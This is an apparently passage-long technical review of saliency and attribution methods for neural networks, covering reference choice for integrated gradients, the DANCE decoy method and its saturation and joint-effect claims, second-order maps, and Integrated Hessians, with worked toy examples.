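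The methods above try to avoid such references by penalising unrealistic images, staying among the training data, or smoothing. When Martino and Tschiatschek turned off the smoothing, the changes to the images became speckled and the scores on their main measure got worse. IG², which also optimises its reference, has no comparable safeguard.

Realistic reference images contain the generator's errors. If the generator redraws a healthy rib slightly differently, the rib has a nonzero distance from the reference and can receive attribution. When Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between each image and its healthy version as a map, 97% of the difference on chest X-rays lay outside the diseased regions with either generator. IG gives less weight to changes that hardly affect the output, which explains why its maps were better than the plain differences. Training a generator also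 takes data and computing time, and Shih and colleagues found that the quality of their references depended on the number of classes and the number of images in each.

Even a perfect reference from another class would explain only why the network chose one class over the other. In the earlier function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), x₁ could stand for "round" and x₂ for "red" in a network that recognises apples. With an orange, (1, 0), as the reference, colour gets all the attribution and shape gets none. This explains well why the network chose "apple" and not "orange", but the network also uses shape, since the output would fall to 0 if the apple were not round. Shih and colleagues leave open how to use their method to explain why a network with many classes chose a class at all.

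### A dissenting account

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject choosing a reference by its output. They point out that Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to seek a near-zero score suits class probabilities but not other outputs. An object detector also predicts the coordinates of a box around each object, and it still returns boxes with nonzero coordinates for a black image. Finding an input that makes every output zero would be nearly impossible.

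They say the user may choose any image as the reference, and the attributions explain the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the reference. They recommend black as the default because both people and networks process images from pixel values that start at 0. For attributions to an inner layer, they feed the black image through the network and use the resulting activations at that layer as the reference. The attributions at every layer then add up to the same difference in output, which avoids the mismatch that Apollo Research encountered with average activations.

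Cui and Fan would judge a map only by its attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output. They explained the class logits of the object detector DETR on 1,194 photographs. The average error was 0.50 when they attributed the logit to features late in the network and 2.66 for earlier features. A method that uses a single gradient had an error of 15.85, but its reference is different and implicit, so they consider the comparison not strictly fair.

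They are right that a map explains the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a reference, and that readers need to know which reference was used. But attribution error only checks completeness, meaning whether the attributions add up to that difference, so it can't identify the right pixels or the right reference. A map that assigned the whole difference to one arbitrary pixel would have zero error. Using black as the default reference also brings back the problem of inputs where zero carries meaning, such as the missing pressure pattern in manometry.

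## How are decoys built, and do they correct saturation?

Decoys don't need a reference input. In *Robust Decoy-enhanced Saliency Maps*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2020) make decoys by changing small patches of an input as much as they can while keeping the network's activations at a chosen layer almost the same. They compute a saliency map for each decoy, then score each pixel by how much its saliency varies across the maps.

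Lu and colleagues call the method DANCE, short for "decoy-enhanced saliency". In the final version of their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021, they list offsetting saturation among its benefits. This is surprising because a decoy should leave the output nearly unchanged, so one would expect it to lie in the same flat region as the input. Integrated gradients, by contrast, deal with saturation by moving the input to where the output still rises.

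### From knockoffs to decoys

The idea of decoys comes from statistics. Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 genes in a group of patients to find which ones help predict a disease. With so many genes, some will look useful by chance. Barber and Candès proposed giving each feature, here each gene, an artificial partner called a knockoff. As *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes the procedure, the researcher builds knockoffs that depend on one another as the real features do, adds them to the data, and compares each feature with its knockoff, for example by the size of their coefficients in a fitted model. A gene that does no better than its knockoff is probably not a real signal. The comparison lets the researcher control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selections that are wrong.

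The researcher must build the knockoffs without using the outcome, here the disease. This rule also applies in *DeepPINK* (2018), an earlier method that Lu and Noble helped develop for selecting the inputs of a neural network. Knockoffs that differ more from the real features make real signals easier to detect.

The search for a decoy uses only the network's layers up to the chosen one and does not depend on the class, so the same set of decoys can be used for the saliency maps of every class. The search also moves the pixels as far from their original values as it can.

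Otherwise the analogy is loose. Knockoffs resemble the real features across a whole population, while a decoy resembles a single input, and only in its activations. The knockoff method compares each real feature with its knockoff, whereas DANCE compares the decoys with one another and leaves the map of the original input out of the score. DANCE also doesn't control its error rate, although Lu and colleagues suggest using decoys for this purpose in future work.

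### Building a decoy

Let x be the input, x̃ the decoy and h(x) the activations at the chosen layer. The definition rests on a swap condition: if one replaces a patch of the original with the same patch of the decoy, the activations must stay the same. Since the decoy differs from the original only inside that patch, the condition is simply h(x̃) = h(x). In practice, Lu and colleagues let each activation change by up to a small tolerance ε. They look for the decoy that maximises

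Σᵢ max(0, s · (x̃ᵢ − xᵢ))

subject to |hⱼ(x̃) − hⱼ(x)| ≤ ε for every activation j

A mask marks the pixels that may change, and every pixel must stay within its valid range. The sign s is +1 for an upward decoy, where only increases count towards the sum, and −1 for a downward decoy, where only decreases count.

For example, suppose the chosen layer has one filter, which adds two neighbouring pixels. If both have a brightness of 0.5, the filter returns 1. It also returns 1 for the pair (1, 0), so the search can raise the first pixel to its maximum if it lowers the second to 0. The pair (0, 1) is an equally good upward decoy.

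For photographs, the patches are 3 by 3 pixels and slide across the image one pixel at a time. An image of 227 by 227 pixels has 225 × 225 = 50,625 patches. To save time, the researchers change 100 patches at once, which leaves 506 masks. Each mask gives an upward and a downward decoy, so a full set has 1,012 decoys.

Because the limit on the activations is hard to enforce exactly, they replace it with a penalty and minimise

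−Σᵢ max(0, s · (x̃ᵢ − xᵢ)) + λ · Σⱼ max(0, |hⱼ(x̃) − hⱼ(x)| − τ)²

Here τ is the largest change in an activation that incurs no penalty, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search doubles λ until it succeeds. It starts with τ = 1 and lowers τ by 5% at a time while the penalty stays at zero. After each step, it resets the pixels outside the mask to their original values. A tanh change of variable keeps the pixels inside the mask within range.

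Most of these techniques come from an adversarial attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small change to the pixels that has a large effect on the network. A decoy instead requires a large change with almost no effect. The search for one starts from a slightly noisy copy of the input because saturation can also zero out the gradients that guide the search.

Computing a decoy and its plain gradient map takes 1.37 times as long as computing the map alone. Using all 1,012 decoys would therefore take nearly 1,400 times as long as one plain map, though a computer can process many in parallel. The researchers got decent results with as few as 16 masks.

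In their slides, Lu and colleagues add that decoys "cannot be out-of-distribution by design", meaning that the network never receives an unfamiliar kind of input. This holds only for the layers above the chosen one, which receive nearly the same activations as before. The pixels can still look unnatural. In the example, the pair (1, 0) replaces a smooth area with a hard edge that the filter does not detect. The abstract of the 2020 paper describes decoys and originals as following the same distribution, while the ICML abstract calls their distributions similar, which is easier to defend.

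### A range, not an average

Any saliency method can supply the maps. If Eᵢ(x̃) is the saliency of pixel i in the map of decoy x̃, the decoy score is

Zᵢ = max Eᵢ(x̃) − min Eᵢ(x̃)

where the maximum and minimum run over all the decoys. Lu and colleagues draw the contrast on their poster: SmoothGrad averages its maps, integrated gradients take a weighted sum, and DANCE takes the range for each pixel.

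A high decoy score means that a pixel's saliency varies a lot across decoys, whether or not it is large. For example, if one pixel has a saliency of 5 in every decoy and another has −1 in half of them and 1 in the rest, their average saliencies are 5 and 0, but their decoy scores are 0 and 2. The score is never negative, so it doesn't indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class. The scores also don't add up to a change in the output.

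VarGrad, a close relative of the decoy method, takes the variance of the gradients at noisy copies of the input. Sarpong and Commey describe it as highlighting features whose gradient is locally unstable. The decoy score is a range, which can only grow as copies are added, whereas a variance converges. If a pixel's saliency followed a normal distribution, its expected range would be about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 decoys, 5.0 with 100 and 6.5 with 1,000. Pixels within one map can still be compared because they all use the same decoys, but scores from maps with different numbers of decoys can't.

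### Fidelity on photographs

Lu and colleagues measured the accuracy of their maps mainly with a score called fidelity. They multiplied the input by its map, which dims the low-scoring pixels, and took the negative logarithm of the network's class score for the result, with an adjustment for the map's average. A lower fidelity score is better. Measures of this kind depend on what replaces the low-scoring pixels, and Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that every choice favours some attribution methods.

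Decoys often improved fidelity a great deal for the VGG16 classifier on ImageNet photographs. In one example from Lu and colleagues' poster, a photograph of a terrier, the plain gradient map scored 11.95 without decoys and 2.44 with them, where lower is better. For a scooter, the score fell from 14.17 to 7.82.

They also tried three alternatives to find out which part of the method was responsible. One replaced the decoys with copies that had a constant colour in place of the original pixels, and another used random noise. Both kept the range. The third kept the decoys but averaged their maps. The table gives the average amount by which DANCE's fidelity score was better, with the p-value in brackets:

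| DANCE compared with | Plain gradient | IG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original map | 1.61 (0.014) | 1.14 (0.087) | 0.41 (0.068) |
| Constant colour, range | 1.26 (0.009) | 0.71 (0.170) | 0.44 (0.058) |
| Random noise, range | 0.51 (0.093) | 0.06 (0.440) | 0.79 (0.003) |
| Decoys, average | 1.80 (<0.001) | 2.53 (<0.001) | 1.80 (0.002) |

The poster concludes that decoys and the range are both essential. The evidence for the range is strong, because averaging the decoys' maps instead did worse than using no decoys, by about 0.2 for plain gradients and 1.4 for the other two methods.

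The evidence for decoys is weaker. For integrated gradients, random noise combined with the range did nearly as well as decoys. Repeating the test with the top 10% and top 40% of pixels gave more support, since decoys beat noise in all six comparisons, five with a p-value below 0.05. But in all nine comparisons, replacing the range with an average did more harm than replacing the decoys with noise.

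The sample was also small. The averages, spreads and p-values in these results imply about 20 photographs.

A localisation test used many more images, all 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set. The researchers drew a box around the bright part of each map and counted it as correct if it overlapped enough with a box drawn by a person. Decoys raised the accuracy of plain gradient maps from 66.2% to 72.2% under one rule for drawing the box, but only from 71.5% to 72.3% and from 66.2% to 66.5% under two others. It's therefore hard to say how much decoys would help under a different rule.

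Decoys also improved the fidelity of several other methods. The average gain was 2.26 for expected gradients, 0.95 for VarGrad and 0.66 for a version of SmoothGrad that takes the range of the noisy maps instead of their average. The methods that average or compare samples used 25 samples per map. Expected gradients are still quite noisy at 25 samples, and the researchers did not establish whether more samples would have helped the original methods.

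The decoy-enhanced maps also passed a basic check. Replacing VGG16's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, broke up the maps, so they depend on what the network has learned.

### Sentences and network traffic

For text, Lu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Each word was its own patch, and the search changed the numbers that represent it. In negative sentences, the decoy-enhanced maps put more weight on words such as "no" and "not".

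Decoys improved fidelity by an average of 0.29 for plain gradients, 0.12 for integrated gradients and 0.02 for SmoothGrad across the test sentences. Replacing each word with a constant vector did just as well for plain and integrated gradients. DANCE did very slightly worse than alternative designs in four of the nine comparisons, and the researchers acknowledge that the alternatives may sometimes work.

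Even the gain over the original maps may not mean much. The plain gradient and IG maps both scored 0.457 on each of the four positive example sentences and 1.003 on the negative one. As negative logarithms, these scores correspond to probabilities of 0.633 and 0.367, which add up to 1. The most likely explanation is that the maps dimmed every sentence to almost nothing, so the network received the same blank input each time. If so, the decoy maps may have scored better only because they left more of the sentence visible.

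The third network labelled internet traffic as harmless or as an attack, using 83 statistics about each connection. The researchers explained 2,000 of its predictions, with these average fidelity scores:

| | Original | Decoys, range | Constant, range | Noise, range | Decoys, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.68 | 1.78 | 2.04 |
| IG | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 2.19 |
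| SmoothGrad | 1.59 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.87 |

DANCE has the best score in every row, but its lead over the original maps is only 0.02 to 0.16. The stated margins of error are around 0.4, though the uncertainty in the differences may be smaller because all the methods explained the same predictions. As with photographs, averaging the decoys' maps was the worst option.

The researchers also argue that DANCE ranked features more sensibly. Minimum packet size and minimum time between packets ranked higher, which fits attackers who send many small packets quickly. The timestamp, which the researchers consider unhelpful for detecting attacks, ranked lower. But recorded attacks take place at particular times, so a network could well have learned to use the timestamp. If it did, the timestamp belonged in the original map.

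### Does matching the activations matter?

On photographs, the constant-colour copies gave worse fidelity than decoys. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the copies' activations differed a lot from the original's in every layer they compared, from the first to the last, while the decoys' activations differed only slightly.

The results on sentences don't fit this explanation well. Replacing a word with a constant vector should change the activations too, yet with plain gradients and integrated gradients it did as well as using a decoy.

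The researchers also consider random noise, blurring and inpainting (filling a patch with content invented to match its surroundings) unsuitable for making the copies. They argue that none of these methods guarantees robustness, and that blurring and inpainting have no clear meaning outside images. Neither objection is about how good the maps are for photographs.

### Can a decoy escape a flat stretch?

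None of these experiments isolates saturation, but a small example can test the claim more directly. The calculations below are not from Lu and colleagues.

In the earlier one-ReLU network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), suppose the input is 2 and the saliency method is plain gradients. The pixel can range from 0 to 3, and the decoys are built to match the ReLU's activation, which is 0 at the input. The upward decoy moves to 3, where the gradient is 0. The downward decoy can move to 1 − ε, where the ReLU returns ε and the gradient is 1. The decoy score is therefore 1 − 0 = 1.

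DANCE has found the feature that the plain gradient missed. Any nonzero ε gives this result. If ε is zero, the downward decoy stops at x = 1, where software usually returns a slope of 0, and the score is also 0. The penalty version avoids this because it never matches the activation exactly. With λ = 10,000 and τ = 0, the best decoy lies at 0.99995, just past the corner.

The example also shows why the range and the search work well together. Only a very small part of the permitted interval, from 1 − ε to 1, has a slope. A random sample would almost always miss this part, but the downward search goes straight to the lower end of the interval.

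However, the score of 1 is the slope at the edge of the flat stretch, and it doesn't measure how much of the output the feature accounts for. Consider a network whose output is 0.99 up to x = 0.99, then rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Raising x from 0 to 2 adds only 0.01 to the output, and IG would give the feature 0.01. The decoy score is still 1 if the decoy's output must match the original output to within a tolerance below 0.01.

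The result also depends on the sharp corner. The earlier function 1 − e^(−5x) flattens gradually, and its gradient at x = 1 is 0.034. Suppose the valid range is 0 to 1 and the decoys must keep the output within 0.01. The upward decoy stays at 1, and the downward decoy reaches 0.82, where the gradient is 0.084, so the decoy score is 0.05. In this example, the score is five times the tolerance, so a smaller tolerance makes the feature look less important.

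### Why the matched layer matters

Put another layer, ReLU(x), in front of the same network:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For inputs from 0 to 3, the new layer returns x unchanged, so the function is the same as before. But a decoy that has to match activations at the new layer must stay between 2 − ε and 2 + ε. When ε is small, the gradient is 0 throughout this interval, so the decoy score falls from 1 to 0.

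The chain rule gives the general reason. Write the network as F(x) = G(h(x)), where h is the part up to the matched layer and G is the rest. The gradient at a decoy is

∂F/∂xᵢ (x̃) = Σⱼ ∂G/∂hⱼ (h(x̃)) · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ (x̃)

If the decoy matches the activations exactly, h(x̃) equals h(x), so the first factor is the same for the input and every decoy. Only the second factor, which comes from the layers up to the matched one, can vary. If the output is flat because G is flat, the first factor is zero and so is every decoy score. Decoys can therefore reveal features hidden by saturation in the early layers, but they don't correct saturation above the matched layer.

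When the decoy's activation has to match only within a tolerance, the first factor can change a little. In the original example, the decoy crossed a corner just above the matched activation, but only because the corner was within the tolerance.

Exact decoys cannot correct saturation from the softmax. They all give the same class probability pₜ, so the factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) is the same for all of them and only dims the whole map evenly.

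Decoys work well with max pooling, a common operation that outputs only the largest of several values. Suppose the matched layer returns max(x₁, x₂), the input is (1, 0.8), and the network's output is that maximum. The plain gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Raising x₂ just above 1 changes the maximum by less than ε, but changes the gradient to 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Both pixels then have a decoy score of 1. This is reasonable, because x₂ would keep the output at 0.8 if x₁ were set to 0.

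Lu and colleagues matched the third layer of VGG16, a network with 16 layers of weights. If their decoys had been exact, the method could have corrected saturation only in a small part of the network. Their results for Grad-CAM fit this account. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the activations and gradients of a late layer, and an exact decoy can't change either. Decoys improved its fidelity by only 0.08, with a p-value of 0.121.

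### The evidence on layers

If decoys improved maps by undoing saturation, one would expect a later matched layer to give better results, since more of the network could then vary. Lu and colleagues found little difference. They tried every convolutional and pooling layer of VGG16 on three photographs. The table gives the average fidelity score across the layers, followed by its standard deviation:

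| | Plain gradient | IG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | 10.23 ± 0.29 | 10.37 ± 0.84 | 9.34 ± 0.51 |
| Bustard | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.003 | 0.06 ± 0.007 |
| Terrier | 2.15 ± 0.50 | 0.97 ± 0.56 | 0.19 ± 0.06 |

They conclude that the method is insensitive to this choice. For the terrier, the spread isn't negligible relative to the average, but it is small compared with the improvement over the original gradient map, which scored 11.95. They suggest that the final classification depends little on the hidden activations, so decoys from different layers should give similar maps. That is hard to reconcile with the original reason for matching activations.

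These results are the best argument against giving the chain rule much weight in practice. A real decoy doesn't reproduce the matched layer's activations exactly, and a large ReLU network has so many linear pieces that even a small change in the activations probably moves the later layers from one piece to another. This can change the gradient above the matched layer.

But such changes may have nothing to do with saturation. A range over many decoys would also reflect the sharp fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues found between images that look identical. It would do so about equally well whichever layer was matched, and also with random noise. This explanation fits the findings on layers and some of the control results, but three photographs are too few to settle the matter.

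The other settings mattered little for the terrier. When the researchers varied the starting value of λ from 10 to 100,000, the fidelity of the enhanced gradient map stayed between 2.29 and 2.44. Patches from 3 to 11 pixels wide gave scores from 1.81 to 2.91.

### What the proofs establish

The first version of *DANCE* proves an upper bound on the decoy score. An upper bound can't show that the method corrects saturation, because a score of zero always satisfies it. Showing that would require a lower bound guaranteeing that an important feature on a flat stretch scores above some positive number.

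Lu and colleagues later proved a stronger version. They showed that the score lies within a constant of a quantity based on the output's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as pixels change. They don't give the size of the constant, and they leave open how tight the bound is. If the constant is larger than the quantity, the theorem still allows a score of zero.

For patches of a single feature, they point to this formula as evidence that the score compensates for saturation. But the second derivative is 0 on the flat stretch of f, so the formula gives a score of 0 there, plus or minus the constant. The actual score of 1 in the earlier example comes entirely from the constant, so the theorem is consistent with a correction there but doesn't predict one.

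### Features with a constant influence

Subtracting the minimum from the maximum creates a fault that the plain gradient doesn't have. If a feature always affects the output at the same rate, its gradient is the same in every decoy and its score is 0, however important it is. Take

F(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) + 3x₂

at the input (2, 1). With a reference of zeros, x₂ accounts for 3 of the output of 4. The plain gradient gives x₂ a score of 3 and misses x₁. DANCE with plain gradients can find x₁, but gives x₂ a score of 0. In this example, it has merely exchanged one blind spot for another.

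The new blind spot sometimes helps. In the earlier three-pixel example, IG ranked two cancelling background pixels above the object pixel. Both background pixels would get a decoy score of 0 because their influence is constant, so the object pixel would rank first. But a pixel whose constant influence accounts for most of the prediction would also get a score of 0.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives every feature of a linear model a score of zero. They say the method is mainly meant for complicated nonlinear models, and leave linear ones to future work. The scores are zero because the subtraction removes the decoys' gradients, which equal the model's weights. Lu and colleagues incorrectly say that linearity makes the gradients themselves zero.

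A pixel can have the same problem in a nonlinear network if it is equally important in every decoy. Lu and colleagues write that important features will "ideally" have large scores, but the definition doesn't ensure this. If one explains the logit of a ReLU network with plain gradients, a pixel gets a score above zero only when some decoy crosses into another linear piece. The borders between pieces are dense in a large network, so scores of exactly zero are probably rare. But the score still favours pixels whose influence changes a lot between decoys over pixels whose influence is large but steady.

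### Combining decoys with integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid this particular fault, because moving a pixel also changes its distance from the reference. In a linear model, a pixel with weight w then gets a score of |w| multiplied by the distance between its highest and lowest values among the decoys. But the pixels that affect the matched layer most are also the ones that decoys can move least. Suppose the matched activation is ax and the output is b times that activation. The pixel can move by only ε/|a| in each direction, so its score is

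|ab| · 2ε/|a| = 2ε|b|

The weight a has dropped out. A pixel with a hundred times the influence on the matched layer gets the same score.

The combination can also undo the correction that integrated gradients made. For f at x = 2 with a reference of 0, IG gives the correct attribution of 1. By completeness, the attribution at each decoy is the output there minus the output at 0. The downward decoy, at 1 − ε, gets 1 − ε, and the upward decoy, at 3, gets 1. The decoy score is therefore ε, which is close to 0.

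The same happens in any network with a single feature. Exact decoys have the same output as the input, so completeness gives them all the same attribution, and the range is 0. With many features, attribution can shift between pixels from one decoy to another. The score measures these shifts instead of the share of the prediction that IG assigns to each pixel.

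## Can these methods show that pixels matter jointly?

Lu and colleagues say that decoy scores reflect the joint effects of neighbouring pixels. This could mean that a pixel's score depends on other pixels, that the map shows which pixels act together, or that it measures how strongly they act together.

In nearly every method, including the plain gradient, a pixel's score depends on other pixels. For the function x₁x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, so x₁ scores 0 when x₂ is 0 and 1 when x₂ is 1. It is much harder to show which pixels act together, or how strongly.

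### Different functions, same map

The functions x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 both return 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). In the product, neither pixel has any effect when the other is 0, while in the average, each pixel adds half its value regardless of the other. In a third function, min(1, x₁ + x₂), either pixel alone is enough to raise the output to 1, as in the two-input network on which deletion failed. The table gives the scores at (1, 1). IG uses the reference (0, 0), and expected gradients use references whose two values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

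| Function | Output with one pixel on | IG | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.083, 0.083 |

IG gives all three functions the same map. Expected gradients give them different totals because their mean outputs over the references differ, but the maps become identical once software rescales them for display. Even the unscaled numbers are ambiguous, because expected gradients assign 0.375 to each input both for the product and for 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂, which has no joint effect.

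A better formula for the scores wouldn't help. The two pixels are interchangeable in all these functions, so any method that treats them alike must score them equally. A map also has only one number per pixel, so it can't hold separate information about each pair. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels but about 1.26 billion pairs.

IG can also give no credit to one of two pixels that matter jointly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0). On the straight line from the reference to the input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so IG gives it the whole output of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. The Shapley value gives each pixel 1/2, because whichever pixel is changed second from its reference value to its input value raises the output from 0 to 1.

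Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". IG identifies x₁ as the bottleneck, since only a higher x₁ would raise the output further. The Shapley value reflects the output's need for both pixels, but a reader can't tell this from the scores, because x₁/2 + x₂/6, in which the pixels have no joint effect, also gets 1/2 and 1/2 at (1, 3).

### What the decoy theorem covers

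Decoy scores distinguish the product of two pixels from their average when the saliency method is the plain gradient. The average has constant gradients, so both pixels score 0. In the product, a decoy that raises one pixel and lowers the other changes both gradients, so both pixels can score above 0.

But a decoy score above 0 doesn't prove that a pixel's effect depends on another pixel. The one-ReLU network f has only one pixel, and its decoy score was 1. The sum f(x₁) + f(x₂) at (2, 2) and max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.8) both give scores of 1 and 1, though the pixels' effects depend on each other only in the max.

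Lu and colleagues base their claim about joint effects on their Theorem 1. It applies to each pixel i in a patch that the decoys change:

| Zᵢ − ½ · |Σₖ (x̃ₖ⁺ − x̃ₖ⁻) · Hₖᵢ| | ≤ C₁

Here Zᵢ is the decoy score, and k runs over the pixels of the patch. x̃⁺ and x̃⁻ are the decoys in which pixel i has its highest and lowest saliency. Hₖᵢ is the second derivative ∂²F/∂xₖ∂xᵢ at the original input, an entry in the full table of second derivatives called the Hessian. Lu and colleagues conclude that the score models dependencies within the patch and may capture edges and textures.

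In a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, the sum has nine terms. Eight link pixel i to a neighbour, and the ninth is the pixel's own curvature, which does not measure joint effects.

The unknown constant C₁ is a bigger problem here than it was for saturation. The proof assumes that a decoy has the same output as the input and expands the output to second order. This gives one equation for the whole patch, which determines the gradient if the patch has only one pixel. If the patch has nine pixels, one equation can't determine all nine gradients, so the proof divides the other eight pixels' terms by the change in pixel i and includes them in the constant. If pixel i hardly changed, the constant can be enormous.

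The sum can also cancel. Take F = x₁(x₂ − x₃), where x₂ − x₃ is a tiny edge detector and x₁ scales its effect. Suppose the matched layer contains x₁ and x₂ − x₃. Exact decoys can then only brighten or darken pixels 2 and 3 equally. The gradients x₂ − x₃, x₁ and −x₁ stay constant, so every pixel gets a decoy score of 0, even though the output is entirely a joint effect.

In a ReLU network, most of the second derivatives in the theorem are zero anyway. The logits are piecewise linear, so any curvature has to come from the softmax. The proof accepts this: it computes the Hessian by differentiating the softmax and treats the slopes of the ReLU and pooling layers as fixed. With two classes, if w is the gradient of the difference between their logits, the result is

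∂²p/∂xₖ∂xᵢ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) · wₖwᵢ

By this measure, almost any two pixels with nonzero weights interact, in proportion to the product of their weights, even if the network only adds the pixels up. The formula contains no more information about pairs than the gradient map does.

With exact decoys, even this contribution disappears. A decoy that matches the activations has the same logits as the input. If it also lies in the same linear piece, the effects of its pixel changes must cancel in every logit, so the sum in the theorem is 0. Exact decoys may well capture joint effects by crossing corners, as they do with max pooling, but the Hessian doesn't include corners, so these effects enter the theorem only through its constant.

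In the proof, the Hessian is also written as a factor times the number of active ReLUs, which is meant to indicate that neighbouring features are jointly activated. But the factor absorbs all the weights, and the number of active ReLUs doesn't identify the pixels that jointly activated them.

The theorem covers only pixels in the same patch, but the score can also depend on pixels outside that patch. Each decoy of a photograph can change up to 900 pixels. Any of these could have caused a jump in a pixel's saliency, and the score does not show which one did.

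Lu and colleagues also give an informal reason to expect joint effects. An important pixel usually acts with its neighbours, so it can vary without changing their combined effect, and its saliency will vary too. This is plausible for photographs, but their experiments measure fidelity, localisation and resistance to attack. A map could do well on all three without identifying any pixels that act together.

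### Second-order and group scores

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, tried to score groups of pixels directly. They searched for the change to at most k of an image's inputs that most increases the network's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled class). This search could find two pixels that matter only together, because it can change both at once.

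Checking every group would take far too long, so they replace the limit on the number of inputs with a penalty. They choose the change Δ that maximises

Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ + ½ Σᵢₖ HᵢₖΔᵢΔₖ − λ₁ Σᵢ |Δᵢ| − λ₂ Σᵢ Δᵢ²

where g is the gradient of the loss and H its Hessian. The λ₁ penalty sets many entries of Δ to exactly zero, and the λ₂ penalty keeps the rest small. The score of input i is |Δᵢ|. They call this version CASO, for "context-aware second-order", and the version without H is CAFO.

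CAFO doesn't capture groups at all. Without H, the formula splits into a separate problem for each input, with the solution

|Δᵢ| = max(0, |gᵢ| − λ₁) / (2λ₂)

CAFO's exact solution is the plain gradient map with the low scores removed and the others reduced. Singla and colleagues judged by eye that their maps were less noisy than gradient maps clipped to have the same share of zeros. Accounting for groups can't explain that difference, because the exact solution keeps the same inputs as a gradient map cut off at λ₁.

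CASO does link the inputs, through H. For a ReLU network, Singla and colleagues derived an exact formula:

H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

The columns of W are the gradients of the logits, p is the list of class probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. Analysing the Hessian of an ImageNet photograph with this formula took about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card and didn't require storing the whole matrix.

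They then proved that H makes little difference when there are many classes and the network is confident. In that case, H has nearly the same direction as the gradient, so including it rescales the map but hardly changes the pattern. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the maps with and without H were nearly the same at high confidence and differed clearly only at low confidence.

Singla and colleagues leave open what happens with few classes, but the two-class case follows from their formula. If d is the difference between the gradients of the two logits, and p is the probability of the labelled class, then g = −(1 − p)d and H = p(1 − p)ddᵀ. When λ₁ = 0, the second-order map is therefore proportional to the gradient map, however confident the network is.

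CASO is conjectured to be more faithful when the model's confidence is low, but this was tested only by looking at maps. Either way, CASO gives each pixel a single score, so even if two pixels raised each other's scores, the map wouldn't show that they were a pair.

### A score for every pair

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, give up the single map and compute a table with a score for every pair of features. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. The IG score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so one can run IG on that function to find how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features, the result is

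Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ has an additional first-order term and represents feature i's own effect. The whole table adds up to F(x) − F(x′). Each row adds up to its feature's IG score, so different kinds of joint effect can produce the same map.

The method separates the three functions from the start of this section. These are the values at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0):

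| Function | Own effect of each pixel | Joint effect, Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0.67 | −0.35 |

A positive joint effect means that the pixels do more together than separately. A negative one means that they partly replace each other.

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network that returns a high output when exactly one of two features is on. At (1, 1), the output is low again, so IG gives both features the same scores as at (0, 0). Integrated Hessians show a negative interaction that cancels the two positive effects. The Hessian at the input would not show this interaction, because the trained network is saturated at all four combinations of on and off.

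The corners of ReLU networks cause trouble here too. In min(1, x₁ + x₂), the second derivatives are 0 except at the corner, so a computer would report a joint effect of 0. The entries of the table would then add up to 1.69 instead of 1. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth function:

SoftPlus(u) = (1/b) · log(1 + exp(bu))

As b increases, this function approaches the ReLU and the computed joint effect approaches −0.35. But the curvature also concentrates around the corner, so the calculation needs more points. With a smaller b, the calculation needs fewer points but explains a network that differs more from the original.

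In their experience, fewer than 300 points are enough, and often about 50. The main obstacle for images is the size of the table, which has about 22.7 billion entries for a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs. Computing one row takes much less time, because software can multiply the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. It is therefore practical to find which pixels interact with one chosen pixel, but much less practical to find which pairs in the whole image interact most.

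Janizek and colleagues directly tested whether Integrated Hessians find the right pairs. They generated data with ten features, in which the correct answer was a sum of 20 known pair effects, and trained a network whose predictions had a correlation of over 0.99 with that answer. They then removed the interactions in the order each method ranked them, retrained the network and measured how fast its error grew. Integrated Hessians beat three of the four alternatives. The paper's main text says they also beat the fourth, a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, but a caption lists it as an exception.

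They also compared two networks that classify film reviews. DistilBERT, a small language model, correctly labelled "this movie was not bad" as positive, and the table showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network labelled it negative, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

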